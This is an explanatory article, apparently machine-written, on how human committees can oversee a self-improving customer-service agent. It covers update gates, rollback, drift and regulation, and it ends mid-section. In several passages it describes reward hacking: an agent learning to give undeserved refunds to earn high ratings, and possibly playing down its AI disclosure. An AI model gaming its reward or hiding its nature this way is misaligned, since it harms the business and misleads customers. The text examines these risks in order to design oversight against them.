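# Human committees that oversee the learning and goals of a self-improving commercial AI agent

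## How a commercial agent learns from outcomes and what an oversight committee does

A self-improving agent is an AI system that acts through software tools and changes itself in response to results such as sales, customer ratings or accepted edits. It keeps changing after release, whereas an ordinary agent stays the same until its developers release a new version. Most self-improving agents run on a large language model, a program trained on a great deal of text to produce text. Companies connect the model to tools so that it can look up an order, edit a file or pay out a refund. An oversight committee is a standing group of people with a written charter, access to the agent's records, and the power to set limits on the agent or stop it. Oversight is difficult largely because a committee meets every few weeks, while some agents change several times a day.

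In this example, an invented retailer has a customer-service agent that holds 20,000 conversations a day and may grant refunds without approval. The retailer wants the agent to settle complaints fairly, follow the refund policy and protect the profit margin. These are the retailer's intended aims, a term that covers its strategic goals and the ethical and legal limits it accepts.

### From an outcome to an update

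Suppose a customer tells a retailer's agent that her kettle arrived cracked. The agent looks up the order, checks the policy and refunds her. The retailer's system stores the conversation with its outcome, a five-star rating. Software then converts the outcome into a number called the reward signal, which at this retailer is the star rating itself. A learning process changes the agent so that it more often behaves in ways that tend to precede high ratings. Any lasting change of this kind is called an update.

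The star rating is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for an aim that the firm cannot measure directly or soon enough. A customer who receives a refund she wasn't entitled to will probably give five stars too. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) sketches a similar case, in which a service agent comes to associate refunds with good feedback and begins to offer them unasked. This is usually called reward hacking, which means raising the reward signal without serving the intended aim.

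Shao and colleagues put the whole loop into one line:

θ' = f(θ, τ, r)

Here θ (theta) stands for everything about the agent that can change: its model, memory, tools and workflow. The record of one task is τ (tau), an alternating list of situations and actions. The feedback on that task is r, which may come from outside the system, such as a customer's rating, or from inside it, such as the agent's critique of its own work. The update rule f takes the current agent, the record and the feedback, and returns the next agent, θ'. Over a series of tasks, the agent updates after each one by θᵢ₊₁ = f(θᵢ, τᵢ, rᵢ), though a firm can instead collect thousands of records and update once. The designer looks for the f that maximizes the sum of u(τᵢ, rᵢ) over all the tasks, where u measures performance.

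That sum has no term for the intended aims. They affect it only so far as somebody has built them into r or u, so the choice of reward signal deserves a committee's attention before almost anything else. Because the agent learns repeatedly, and each record τᵢ comes from the agent as it stood at that point, an early change alters the evidence for later ones. For example, once the retailer's agent has become a little freer with refunds, it collects more records of well-rated refunds to learn from.

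*A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng and colleagues, 2025) describes the same loop in different notation and adds three conditions for calling an agent self-evolving. The change must come from the agent's own experience, it must last, and the system must be able to start learning by itself. A chatbot that follows a customer's request to "keep it short" for only the rest of one conversation doesn't qualify, because the change doesn't last. The survey also describes evolution with no human involvement as an aspiration rather than the norm at the time it was written. Some products on sale in autumn 2026 come closer to it, according to their vendors.

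### Four parts that can change

Shao and colleagues describe working methods for changing each part. A model can set itself coding tasks, attempt them and train on the results. An agent can save past successes and failures in memory and retrieve the relevant ones for a new task, or distil them into general strategies. It can also write a tool for one job and keep it for the next, or fetch code from a public repository. A method called AFlow improves the workflow by searching through many possible sequences of steps, written as code, guided by the results of running them.

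Written instructions are not listed separately here. Gao and colleagues group them with memory as "context", the text that the model reads before it acts, and the table uses the same grouping. The table's judgements are rough and assume that the firm keeps copies of every version.

| Part | What an update alters | How visible the change is | How reversible the change is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | The numbers inside the language model | Poorly: nobody can read the difference, and only tests of behaviour reveal it | As a whole: engineers can restore a saved copy but cannot reliably remove a single lesson |
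| Memory | Stored cases, lessons and instructions | Well, entry by entry; the effect depends on which entries the agent retrieves | Easily: staff can delete or restore an entry |
| Tools | Code, and the descriptions that guide its use | Fairly well to an engineer, though a flaw in borrowed code can escape notice | Easily, unless other tools or steps rely on it |
| Workflow | The order of steps, checks and hand-offs | Well on paper; the consequences of a dropped check are harder to foresee | Easily: engineers can restore the old sequence |

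Rollback returns the agent to an earlier version but does not undo actions the agent has already taken. If the retailer's agent has paid out 3,000 undeserved refunds, rolling it back does not recover the money. Rollback also has to cover all four parts together, because restoring last week's model while keeping this week's memory produces a combination that nobody has tested.

A firm can partly control how readable its agent's changes are. The Decoder's *Microsoft's SkillOpt boosts GPT-5.5 by using nothing but a trained Markdown file* describes a method that leaves the model frozen and changes only a short instruction document. A second language model reads logs of the agent's work and proposes a limited number of additions, deletions or replacements at each step. The method keeps an edit only if the agent then does better on a set of held-back tasks. A committee member could read the resulting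 file in a few minutes and know what the learning process had written, though not how the agent would behave in every case.

### Who approves an update

Products now on sale involve people at different points. In Foundry, Microsoft's platform for building agents, a developer picks a starting version, a set of test tasks and the scoring criteria. An optimizer then generates and scores candidates, and the developer compares the results and promotes one. Microsoft's *Agent optimizer in Foundry Agent Service overview (preview)* (2026) lists what the optimizer can improve: instructions, skills (files of instructions for particular tasks), tool descriptions and the choice of model. Microsoft labels the optimizer a preview and does not recommend it for production work. InfoQ's *Microsoft Foundry Adds an Optimization Loop for Production Agents* (2026) still reported that status in November.

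A related Microsoft feature starts from records of live conversations. Komma, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning agent skills from production traces*, illustrate it with a real retail agent that told a customer he could cancel a $33 order for a full refund. The agent's instructions set a $5 fee after two hours, so the refund should have been $28. The system logged no error, the response time was normal, and other conversations that week contained the same mistake. The feature reads a sample of such records, drafts a skill to correct the pattern, and discards any lesson it cannot support with a quotation from the record. It saves each accepted draft as a version that nobody can edit afterwards. The developer, not the feature, attaches a skill to a live agent, and the developer can undo it. If a team has no scoring method, the software writes a rubric, so a developer who chooses by the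 score is sometimes relying on criteria that software wrote. In Microsoft's internal tests, that rubric indicated the right direction in 31 of 35 runs.

A largely automatic process can still include human decisions. *Improve production agents with closed-loop evaluations in Microsoft Foundry* (Microsoft, 2026) describes a cycle that starts with a timer or an alert. People review the labels on sampled conversations, the optimizer searches for a better configuration, and an engineer reviews the proposed change, which must then pass a regression suite (tests of things the agent could already do) before release. Together these checks form an update gate, the set of checks that an update must pass before it reaches customers. After each release, the new version becomes the baseline for the next comparison. This is sensible engineering, but many small changes, each tolerable when compared with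 the previous version, can add up to a large one. A committee would therefore also want to compare candidates with a fixed baseline, a frozen version that it once approved.

Snowflake, a data company, has a person individually approve each lesson its agent stores. Snowflake's *Eliminate Agent Accuracy Loss with Long-Term Cortex Memory* demonstrates this with a sales agent. A user asks how many orders the firm had in 2025, gets the answer 11,450, and clicks thumbs-down, commenting that the count looks too high. A language model reads the complaint alongside the record and drafts a question about whether some orders should be excluded. The person responsible for that area of the business supplies the rule that orders marked "internal" are tests, and approves the lesson. Snowflake stores it as a row in a table without changing the model, and the agent retrieves the lesson when a similar question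 arises.

Snowflake reports that three such lessons raised accuracy on 33 new questions from 48% to 100%. Snowflake ran the test itself, on synthetic data, and had deliberately withheld exactly three business rules from the agent. The test shows that the mechanism can supply a missing fact, but not how well it would teach an agent when to be generous, since no single row can determine that. The workload is also a concern, because if one in a hundred of the retailer's conversations produced a draft lesson, somebody would have to judge 200 a day.

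Autoloop, which the software company Kore.ai launched in October 2026, lets updates go live after automatic checks. *Kore.ai launches Autoloop to keep tuning enterprise AI agents* (Riley, 2026) reports that the customer sets goals and the software keeps adjusting the agent to meet them after deployment. Kore.ai's press release, *Kore.ai Launches Autoloop, the Optimization Engine That Keeps AI Agents Performing*, lists seven goals, including task completion, adherence to business rules, safety and cost. It claims that the software scores every change against all seven, so that cutting costs cannot damage the other goals without being detected. This would guard against the crudest reward hacking, but only for harms that one of the seven scores picks up. *Kore.ai launches Autoloop to optimise enterprise AI agents* (Salivio, 2026) describes the engine as making changes and then rechecking the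 outcome, so it is not entirely clear how much checking happens before customers encounter the new version. These are the company's claims at launch, and none of the three accounts includes an independent test of them.

The same product may also allow closer control. *Autoloop*, a brief product listing by Foroudian and a weaker source than the others, describes three modes: one applies changes automatically, one waits for human approval and one only recommends changes. If the listing is accurate, a setting determines whether the agent is supervised, and a committee should know who can change it. Vendors' descriptions of human oversight can be ambiguous. CXM Today's *Decagon launches self improving AI agent for CX* quotes a vice-president at Decagon, which sells customer-service agents, as saying that teams "set the direction and review the work" while the software diagnoses, tests and edits.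 "Review" could mean approving changes before release or checking the results afterwards.

None of this is common yet. Kore.ai's release cites a forecast by the research firm Gartner that most AI agents will include autonomous learning techniques by 2030, up from fewer than 5% in 2026. Some systems also learn more slowly. *Agent-in-the-Loop* (2025) describes a customer-support system that uses the judgements of human staff to update its model, and reports that this cut the retraining cycle from months to weeks. A committee that meets monthly could just about keep up with that cycle.

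### The committee and its neighbours

Several people can claim to oversee an agent, and their jobs are easy to confuse. An operator approves single actions. At the retailer, this might be a supervisor who confirms any refund above $200. She can stop a bad payment, but she can't see from her queue that the average has gradually risen among the refunds she doesn't review.

An internal control team checks whether the firm's safeguards exist and work. *Scaling AI with Adaptive Governance* (Lanzolla, Pagani and Tucci, 2026) studies a bank where an independent model-risk unit reviews a lending model's documentation before launch, and internal audit later verifies that staff followed the required steps. An outside auditor comes from another organisation, periodically examines the agent or the committee's work, and reports its findings. The auditor is useful because it does not depend on the people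 who profit from the agent, but it has no direct control over the agent.

The committee decides what the agent is for and how much it may change. The closest example in Lanzolla and colleagues' article is a global bank's committee on uses of AI. For each approved use, that committee recorded the level of risk, the compulsory controls, and who could approve changes to the model and under what conditions. The bank then built these requirements into its lending software so that staff could not skip a step, and any exception needed signatures from both the business and risk sides. The article draws on interviews with senior staff at seven organisations between 2022 and 2025, so it is better evidence of how managers describe their procedures than of how well the procedures work.

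It also separates systems that stay within fixed rules from systems that adapt in use. Lanzolla and colleagues say that controls set in advance work well for some uses, including customer-service chatbots. In their view, adaptive systems also need continuing checks on whether outcomes remain acceptable. By that reasoning, the retailer's agent becomes an adaptive system when the firm switches on learning, even if customers notice no change.

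The retailer's agent updates every five hours, the same interval that Cursor, a maker of coding software, has reported for its own model. The committee meets every 30 days. Between meetings the agent goes through 144 updates and 600,000 conversations, so each update draws on roughly 4,170 conversations. If the committee spent ten minutes on every update, the meeting would last 24 hours, and most of the versions discussed would already have been replaced.

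Committee members can approve a permitted range of change, the limits within which the agent may update without a new human decision. The agent might be free to reword its replies and reorder its questions, but not to raise its own refund ceiling. The committee can also name a duty officer with authority to pause the agent or roll it back between meetings. Salesforce, for example, says it monitors its own Agentforce agent every 15 minutes, reviews its performance each week and holds a broader checkpoint each month. The retailer's agent holds about 208 conversations in 15 minutes, so an officer who catches a wrong refund amount that quickly has a manageable number of customers to write to.

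Fast monitoring suits faults that show up immediately, but it can miss drift, which is change in the agent's behaviour that accumulates over updates without anyone deciding on it. Experiments have produced drift in similar agents. For example, a refund rate that rises slightly with each update may never trigger a 15-minute alarm. To find such a rise, the committee has to compare the current version with the one it approved 144 updates ago.

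## What laws, standards and design proposals ask a committee to review

Regulators have written very little specifically for an agent like the retailer's. Most of the relevant rules bind developers of the largest AI models, makers of medical devices, banks, and firms that trade shares by computer. In writing them, regulators had to decide how humans could stay in charge of something that changes or acts faster than they can meet. A committee overseeing the retailer's agent faces a similar problem, so it can borrow from these texts even where it has no duty to follow them. The texts are evidence of what regulators ask for, while the case histories cover how well real committees perform.

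### Who reports to the committee

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence comes closer than any other text to prescribing an oversight committee. President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it on 29 September 2026. ("Super intelligence" is now the administration's official term for AI.) The accord addresses companies that train and deploy frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models.

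*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of oversight. First, each company should run internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) in training and in use. Cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats receive particular attention, and companies should also make sure their models do not break into computer systems. Second, an internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes the faults they reveal. Third, an independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls. Fourth, an independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the people who run the controls, the internal team and the outside auditor, and makes sure the company corrects the problems they find.

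The reporting lines are the part most worth copying. A committee that hears only from the engineers who run the refund agent relies on them to report their own mistakes. If an internal checker and an outside auditor also report to it separately, the committee has three accounts of the same controls and can ask about any differences.

The Accord's subject matter is less useful to a retailer. An agent that slowly became too generous with refunds would not alarm anyone watching for cyberattacks. The term "alignment" is broad enough to cover that problem, but the Accord contains no guidance on commercial aims, reward signals or learning from customers.

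The Accord is also not legally binding. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reports that the White House announced no enforcement mechanism. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), notes that few companies train frontier models while many more deploy them, and leaves open whether the deployers will adopt the Accord. A retailer that rents a frontier model could choose to adopt it, but can't assume that its supplier has signed. Microsoft, which makes the Foundry platform, is not a party, because its chief executive attended the White House meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

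By early December 2026, the only published follow-through was a timetable. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports the White House's account of a 3 December meeting with the signatories. The companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the external auditor by 31 December, and to announce by then how they would put the internal controls in place. They committed to minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. The commitment on the board committee is weaker, since each company "will aim to" have it meet by the same January date. An auditor could therefore start work before the committee that should receive its reports has met.

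### What directors already owe

Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, whose law already gives directors a binding duty of oversight. The duty is named after a 1996 case about Caremark, a health-care company whose employees had allegedly paid doctors for referring patients. Delaware's Court of Chancery reasoned that directors must try in good faith to have a system that brings them important information, including whether the company is obeying the law. In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), the state's Supreme Court said directors fail in this duty if they never set up a reporting system or controls, or if they set them up and then consciously ignore them.

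*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) shows what judges look for in a board's oversight. Three people died after the ice-cream maker Blue Bell sold products containing listeria. The Delaware Supreme Court let a shareholder's claim against the directors proceed because, on the facts alleged, the board had no committee for food safety, no process requiring managers to report on it and no schedule for discussing it. The company pointed out that its managers had followed various food-safety rules, but the court rejected this defense because the claim was about the board's own monitoring of the company's most important risk.

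If the retailer is a Delaware company, its directors owe this duty whether or not the company uses AI. To hold them liable, a shareholder must show bad faith, and careless oversight is not enough. In a 2009 case about Citigroup's mortgage losses, the Court of Chancery also declined to hold directors liable merely for failing to foresee a business risk. A refund agent that wastes money has probably caused an ordinary business loss. Directors would be in a much worse position if they knowingly ignored reports that the agent had learned to tell customers they had no right to a refund when consumer law gave them one.

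The Caremark cases give the retailer a good reason to keep a meeting schedule, minutes, and a reliable way for bad news about the agent to reach the board, but they do not prescribe an AI committee or list the reports it should read. In a 2023 case involving McDonald's, the Court of Chancery held that corporate officers owe a similar duty within their own areas, so an executive responsible for the agent could owe one too.

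### What a supervisor must be able to do

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight only for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires the provider, usually the company that develops the system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively during use. Those people must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. They must also remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. Under Article 26, the organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

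Article 14 suits a person who watches a system's outputs and can refuse them, but it has little bearing on a committee that has to judge how a system is changing. Article 15(4) is more relevant because it covers high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. Developers must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence the data that the system later learns from. They must also deal with any loop that remains.

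The refund agent has such a loop because it learns from its own well-rated refunds. Under the article, the developer chooses the remedy. The retailer could, for example, have the fixed baseline handle a small random share of complaints, so that some of the evidence comes from a version that the learning has not changed.

These duties will apply later than the EU first planned. The amending regulation, usually called the AI Omnibus, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The deadline for stand-alone high-risk systems moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Systems inside products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices, have until 2 August 2028. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* lists biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services among the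 stand-alone fields, and National Law Review adds credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure.

An ordinary refund agent is not on that list, but it could be if the retailer also let it assess whether customers were creditworthy enough to pay in instalments. A self-improving agent might move towards such a task by adding a tool or a step to its workflow, without anyone at the firm having considered the legal consequences. That is a good reason to keep changes of purpose outside the permitted range.

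Under Article 111(2), most high-risk systems already on the market before the start date are exempt until their design changes significantly. It is not obvious when a series of small automatic updates would add up to a significant change.

Article 50 of the Act does apply to the retailer if it serves customers in the EU. It includes a duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* confirms that the article's transparency duties have applied since 2 August 2026 despite the other delays. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) notes one exception, which gave generative systems already on the market by that date until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output in a machine-readable form. Customers might give higher ratings when they believe they are talking to a person, so an agent that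 learns from ratings could begin to play down the disclosure. The retailer should therefore put the notice somewhere that updates cannot alter.

### Changes approved in advance

Under the EU AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must carry out a conformity assessment, showing that the system meets the Act's requirements, before it goes on sale. A "substantial modification" requires a new assessment. Applied literally to a system that learns, this rule could require a new assessment after many of its updates, so Article 43(4) exempts changes that the provider determined at the time of the first assessment and described in the technical documentation. The provider must also document how the system will continue to comply as it changes, but the Act does not set out what a good plan contains.

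The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gives a fuller answer. Since a change of law in December 2022, a manufacturer can ask the FDA to authorise a predetermined change control plan together with a medical device. The manufacturer may then make the planned changes without a fresh application for each one. The FDA issued final guidance on such plans for devices with AI in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. It recommends three parts:

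- **Description of modifications.** The manufacturer lists the specific changes it intends to make. It states whether software or people will put each one into effect, and whether the change will be the same on every device or differ from one hospital to another. The changes must keep the device within its intended use.
- **Modification protocol.** The manufacturer explains how it will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and release the update. It sets the pass marks beforehand. If a modified version fails, the manufacturer records the failure and does not release it.
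- **Impact assessment.** The manufacturer compares the device with and without each change, weighs the benefits against the risks, and explains how the protocol controls those risks. It also considers how the changes affect one another and what happens if it makes all of them.

The FDA's rules for device manufacturers don't apply to the retailer, but its committee could ask for the same three documents. The description might let the agent reword replies, reorder questions and decide when to offer a replacement before a refund. The protocol would specify which conversations the agent may learn from and which test cases must never enter the learning process. The impact assessment would cover, for instance, whether a friendlier tone leads more customers to ask for money.

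The FDA's interest in cumulative effects is especially relevant here because small changes compound. Suppose the retailer's plan lets each update raise the average refund by no more than 0.1%. The agent updates 144 times between meetings, and 1.001¹⁴⁴ is about 1.155, so the average refund could rise by more than 15% in a month without any update breaking the rule. A workable plan also needs a limit on the total change from the fixed baseline.

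The FDA's approach depends on a manufacturer being able to identify each modification and test it properly before release. It is harder to apply to an agent that updates every five hours and can store new memories between updates. The retailer would have to describe types of change and let software test each individual change.

In 2011, the Federal Reserve and another US banking regulator issued guidance on model risk, known as SR 11-7. It asked banks to validate models before use, monitor them afterwards and validate material changes. It also asked for "effective challenge", meaning criticism from people who understand the model, do not depend on its success and have enough influence to get the bank to act. The guidance worked best when somebody had decided to change the model. In 2021, the regulators asked for public comments on AI in finance and acknowledged that models that update on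 their own are difficult to validate.

US regulators replaced SR 11-7, their model-risk guidance for banks, in April 2026. The revised guidance still covers conventional models, including those that banks recalibrate, but excludes generative and agentic AI because the technology is new and changing quickly. A bank with a refund agent like the retailer's would therefore have no American model-risk guidance designed for it. In Britain, the Prudential Regulation Authority expects banks to account for dynamic recalibration in their model controls, under its statement SS1/23, in effect since May 2024. Both documents are written for banks, so they don't apply to a retailer unless it also owns one.

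### Limits for a system that outruns its supervisors

Trading firms have the most extreme version of the problem of software acting faster than people can review it, since an algorithm can send thousands of orders before a person has read the first alert. RTS 6, the EU's standard on algorithmic trading, binds investment firms that trade this way. It does not apply to retailers, but it is useful here because it divides decisions among software, individuals and senior management according to how quickly each can act.

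Software applies the fastest controls. It blocks any order that exceeds preset limits on price, value or volume. After a trading strategy has run a set number of times, the software also disables the trading system until a designated member of staff switches it on again. While the system operates, both the trader in charge and an independent risk-control function must monitor trading in real time, and alerts must appear within five seconds of the event that triggers them.

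If something goes badly wrong, the firm must be able to use a kill function that immediately cancels any or all of its unfilled orders. Compliance staff must always be able to reach someone who can operate it. Changes to the algorithm go through a slower process. Someone designated by senior management must authorise each deployment and substantial update, and the firm must test in an environment separate from live trading. Once a year, the firm assesses and validates its systems and controls, and senior management approves the resulting report.

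Much of this also applies to the refund agent. Its version of an order limit would be a maximum refund that the agent cannot alter, plus a maximum total per hour. The repetition counter could cover learning as well as payments. After 34 automatic updates, about a week's worth, the agent would stop learning until the duty officer had looked at the record and restarted the updates.

The kill function cancels pending orders but can't reverse completed trades. A retailer that pays refunds instantly has nothing to cancel by the time the duty officer presses stop. If it held each payment for an hour, the officer could intercept the refunds from roughly 830 conversations. Customers would wait slightly longer, and the committee would have to decide whether the protection justified the delay.

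The rapid alerts in RTS 6, like any fast monitoring, can miss drift. The standard also leaves firms to judge which updates are "substantial", which is difficult when an algorithm changes a little at a time.

### Approving the update instead of the action

Many firms supervise agents by approving individual actions, as when a supervisor confirms a large refund. *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (Nguyen, Raha and colleagues, 2026), a survey on humanoid robots that learn after delivery, argues for approving updates instead, because certifying such a robot means certifying a process that can produce new behaviour. Approving individual actions comes too late to prevent the change that caused them, and with 20,000 conversations a day, it would also overwhelm the retailer's staff.

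Nguyen and colleagues arrange the checks in five layers. A trust region limits how far one update can move the system, so that a harmful change is small enough to notice and reverse. A verification gate tests the new version in simulation. A rule against regression forbids any update that worsens a chosen set of safety-critical skills, even if it improves overall performance. An alignment check compares the system's evolving objectives with what its operator and users want. The fifth layer, which the survey calls a human envelope, surrounds the others and lets people pause learning, restore a version that worked, and exempt some components from all updates; it is the only layer that can still help after an update has gone live.

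The survey also proposes measures that would fit easily into a committee's papers. One is the safety-regression rate:

σ(T) = (number of versions outside the permitted region) ÷ T

Here T is the number of update steps in the period. If 3 of the agent's 144 versions in a month were outside the limits, σ would be about 2.1%. Another measure is the forgetting rate, φ. For each previously mastered skill, the firm subtracts the current score from the best score so far, then averages the differences. Suppose the refund agent has lost 1 point on calculating fees, none on checking identity, and 15 on passing suspected fraud to a person. Then φ is (1 + 0 + 15) ÷ 3, or about 5.3 points. Because φ uses the best score so far, it can reveal a decline too gradual to show up between one version and the next. But the average makes the loss in fraud handling look modest, so a committee should also see the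 largest individual loss.

This is a proposal from a different field. Nguyen and colleagues report that no existing humanoid system explicitly enforces their rule against regression, so nobody has yet shown that the five layers work together. They also warn that a verification gate is only as reliable as the simulation behind it, so the retailer's simulated customers must complain, exaggerate and haggle much as real ones do.

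The agent's actions need controls even when its updates require approval. An acceptable version of the agent can still make a disastrous payment, perhaps because a customer has tricked it. RTS 6 requires both limits on every order and authorisation for substantial updates, and the retailer should probably use both kinds of control too.

The definition of an update also matters. If every stored memory counts as an update, the retailer might have hundreds a day, but if memories don't count, the agent can change its behaviour through them without anyone checking. A sensible compromise is to send every lasting change through the automatic gate and have people review only the unusual ones.

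### The review agenda

The table lists eight standing items for a committee, based on these texts. The frequencies and the division of responsibility are judgements for an agent of the retailer's size and speed, and no law prescribes them. "Gate" means the automatic checks in the update gate.

| Item | Evidence to request | How often | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective and reward signal | A written statement of the intended aims; the exact formula for the reward; known ways to raise it without serving the aims, such as undeserved refunds | Before learning starts, at every proposed change, and in full each quarter | Committee |
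| Feedback data | The share of customers who leave ratings and how they differ from the others; a sample of five-star refunds, with a verdict on each under the refund policy | Monthly | Gate rejects incomplete or suspicious records; committee decides which kinds of feedback count |
| Permitted range of change | Each limit, how close the agent is to it, and any request to widen it | Enforcement at every update; review monthly | Committee sets the limits; gate enforces them; duty officer may tighten them |
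| Update log | What changed, which data prompted it, and who or what approved it; the total change since the fixed baseline | An entry for every update; a weekly sample for the duty officer; a monthly summary for the committee | Gate blocks an update without a complete entry; duty officer investigates unusual ones |
| Tools and permissions | Every tool the agent can use, with its spending limit; any tool that the agent wrote or fetched | At every change; the full list each quarter | Gate blocks unlisted tools; duty officer may withdraw a tool; committee approves new powers over money or personal data |
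| Test results | Scores beside those of the previous version and the fixed baseline; failures; any tests that staff have dropped | Every update; a monthly summary | Gate applies the pass marks; committee sets them |
| Overrides and incidents | Decisions that staff reversed; complaints; pauses; the time between a fault and the response | Serious incidents within hours; the rest monthly | Duty officer pauses the agent or rolls it back; committee approves a restart after a serious incident |
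| Rollback readiness | The date and length of the last rehearsal; whether it restored the model, memory, tools and workflow together; losses that a rollback could not recover | A monthly rehearsal; a quarterly report | Duty officer orders a rollback; committee sets the longest acceptable recovery time |

Most of the rows have a clear precedent. For example, the permitted range comes from Article 43(4) and the FDA's plans, and the arrangements for pausing the agent resemble those in RTS 6. The reward signal has less support in these texts. The AI Act requires the technical documentation of a high-risk system to state what the system is designed to optimise, but no text discussed here requires a board committee to read that statement and ask whether it describes what the company wants.

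In the last column, the gate decides questions that the committee has already reduced to a number, such as whether a test score exceeds the pass mark. The duty officer acts alone and often in a hurry, so may restrict the agent but not give it more freedom. Decisions that widen the agent's powers or change its purpose go to the committee. The committee also decides whether to restart the agent after a serious incident, because the person who ordered the pause will be under pressure to end it.

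The duty officer needs at least two switches. One stops the agent from learning but lets the current version keep serving customers. The other takes that version out of service and hands its work to the fixed baseline or to human staff. An officer who can only shut everything down will hesitate, since each hour without an agent affects more than 800 customers. Freezing the learning is much less disruptive, so the officer can do it on suspicion alone.

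For example, the committee might approve a baseline when the average refund is $18.00 per complaint and allow a rise of up to 5%, to $18.90. If the average reaches that limit on day 19 of the month, the gate stops accepting updates, and the duty officer confirms the freeze and leaves the current version in service. If the sales director then asks for a limit of 8% so that learning can resume, the officer has no authority to agree.

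At the meeting, the committee asks how the fixed baseline would have handled the same complaints. The baseline would have paid an average of $18.70, because a courier damaged an unusual number of expensive items that month. Learning therefore accounts for only $0.20 of the $0.90 rise. The committee keeps the 5% limit but decides to measure it from what the baseline would have paid on the same complaints. It also asks for a sample of cases in which the two versions disagreed, since some of those refunds may have been wrong, and even $0.20 across several hundred thousand complaints is a lot of money.

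No automatic gate could have made that decision, because somebody had to judge whether the number, though correct, still measured the right thing. The committee could settle this in perhaps half an hour because the log, the baseline and the division of authority already existed. Without them, a sales director citing a target would have had to argue it out with an engineer citing a graph.

The product listing for Autoloop presents human approval of updates as a setting that can be switched off. Permission to switch it off belongs in the row on tools and permissions, and only the committee should grant it.

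### What an outside auditor would be certifying

The Accord gives outside auditors a formal role, but Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that it does not define what qualifications they need, what counts as independence or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality. An evaluator might accept a narrow scope or judge controls it helped to design, and customers could still mistake a favourable report for approval of the whole system.

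Desai runs a firm that sells accredited assessments of this kind, so she would gain from stricter rules about who may carry them out, but the gap is real. Business Standard also reports that the Accord establishes no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. Its signatories have agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. The law firm Crowell & Moring suggests that such meetings may raise antitrust concerns, and notes that plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to slow AI development. It also mentions new California laws that create a process for validating AI auditors, so states may supply some of the missing definitions.

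Without a common standard, a board committee cannot easily tell a demanding audit from a lenient one. The argument for waiting is that a standard written now might require every auditor to run tests that soon become outdated, and Desai herself cautions that an expensive process could exclude smaller developers.

A standard for ordinary software might overlook how often a self-improving agent changes. Desai welcomes a new service that combines an established security examination with technical tests of AI agents, which the assessors repeat every quarter. That would be frequent for most products, but the retailer's agent is updated about 432 times in 90 days, so an auditor who tested one version in January would have tested something that customers stopped using the same day. A useful audit would examine the process that produces the versions. It would check whether the gate blocks what it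 should, whether the log is complete, and whether anyone has widened the permitted range without the committee's approval.

Even without a national standard, the retailer's contract can require the auditor to disclose any work it has done for the agent's vendor and to state which updates and controls it examined. It can also give the auditor direct access to the update log and the right to report to the committee without first showing the findings to the team that runs the agent.

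## Theoretical limits on supervising a system that learns between meetings

Even with a complete update log and a demanding auditor, a committee oversees an agent that starts changing again as soon as the meeting ends. Part of the difficulty is arithmetic, and diligence cannot remove it. The rest comes from economics and reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns by trial and error to maximize reward. The retailer has to deal with delay, the number of updates, the gap between proxies and aims, and the risk that the agent learns the wrong lesson from being corrected.

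### What a fault costs while it waits

The loss from a steady fault depends on how quickly it loses money and how long it lasts:

loss = loss per day × (days to detect + days to decide + days to roll back)

Suppose an update makes the agent give unwarranted refunds in an additional 1% of conversations. With 20,000 conversations a day, that means 200 extra refunds, which at $25 each cost $5,000 a day. If the committee meets every 30 days and the fault is equally likely to begin on any day, it runs for an average of 15 days before the next meeting and costs about $75,000. If it begins just after a meeting, it costs $150,000. If an alert reaches the duty officer, who rolls the agent back within a day, the cost is $5,000.

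A duty officer therefore solves most of the problem for sudden faults by shortening the time it takes to make a decision, though detecting the fault still takes just as long.

Detection is harder when a fault builds up gradually. Suppose half of the agent's conversations normally end in a refund, about 10,000 refunds a day, and demand is steady. Chance alone typically moves that total up or down by about 70, so a sudden jump of 200, or one percentage point, has a good chance of setting off an alarm on the first day. If the same rise develops evenly over 30 days, the daily total grows by fewer than seven refunds each day. The daily excess doesn't reach 200 until the day of the meeting, when the fault has already cost $77,500. A running total of refunds since the last approved version can reveal the fault sooner. By day 16 it is about 900 refunds too high, more than three times the typical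 effect of chance over that period, and the loss is about $23,000.

Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, doubt that emergency stops and rollbacks will always work. Somebody must specify in advance what should trigger an emergency stop, which is difficult for an agent that meets new situations. Rollback requires a safe state to return to, and there may not be one after an irreversible action.

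At the retailer, rollback cannot take back a home address that the agent gave to the wrong caller, or find the customers who left believing they had no right to a refund. Fraudsters will also remember a story that worked. The restored agent will learn from the faulty period again unless engineers remove that period's records from the training data. Faster correction does little for harms like the disclosed address, so controls on them need to take effect before the agent acts.

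### How many harmful updates get through

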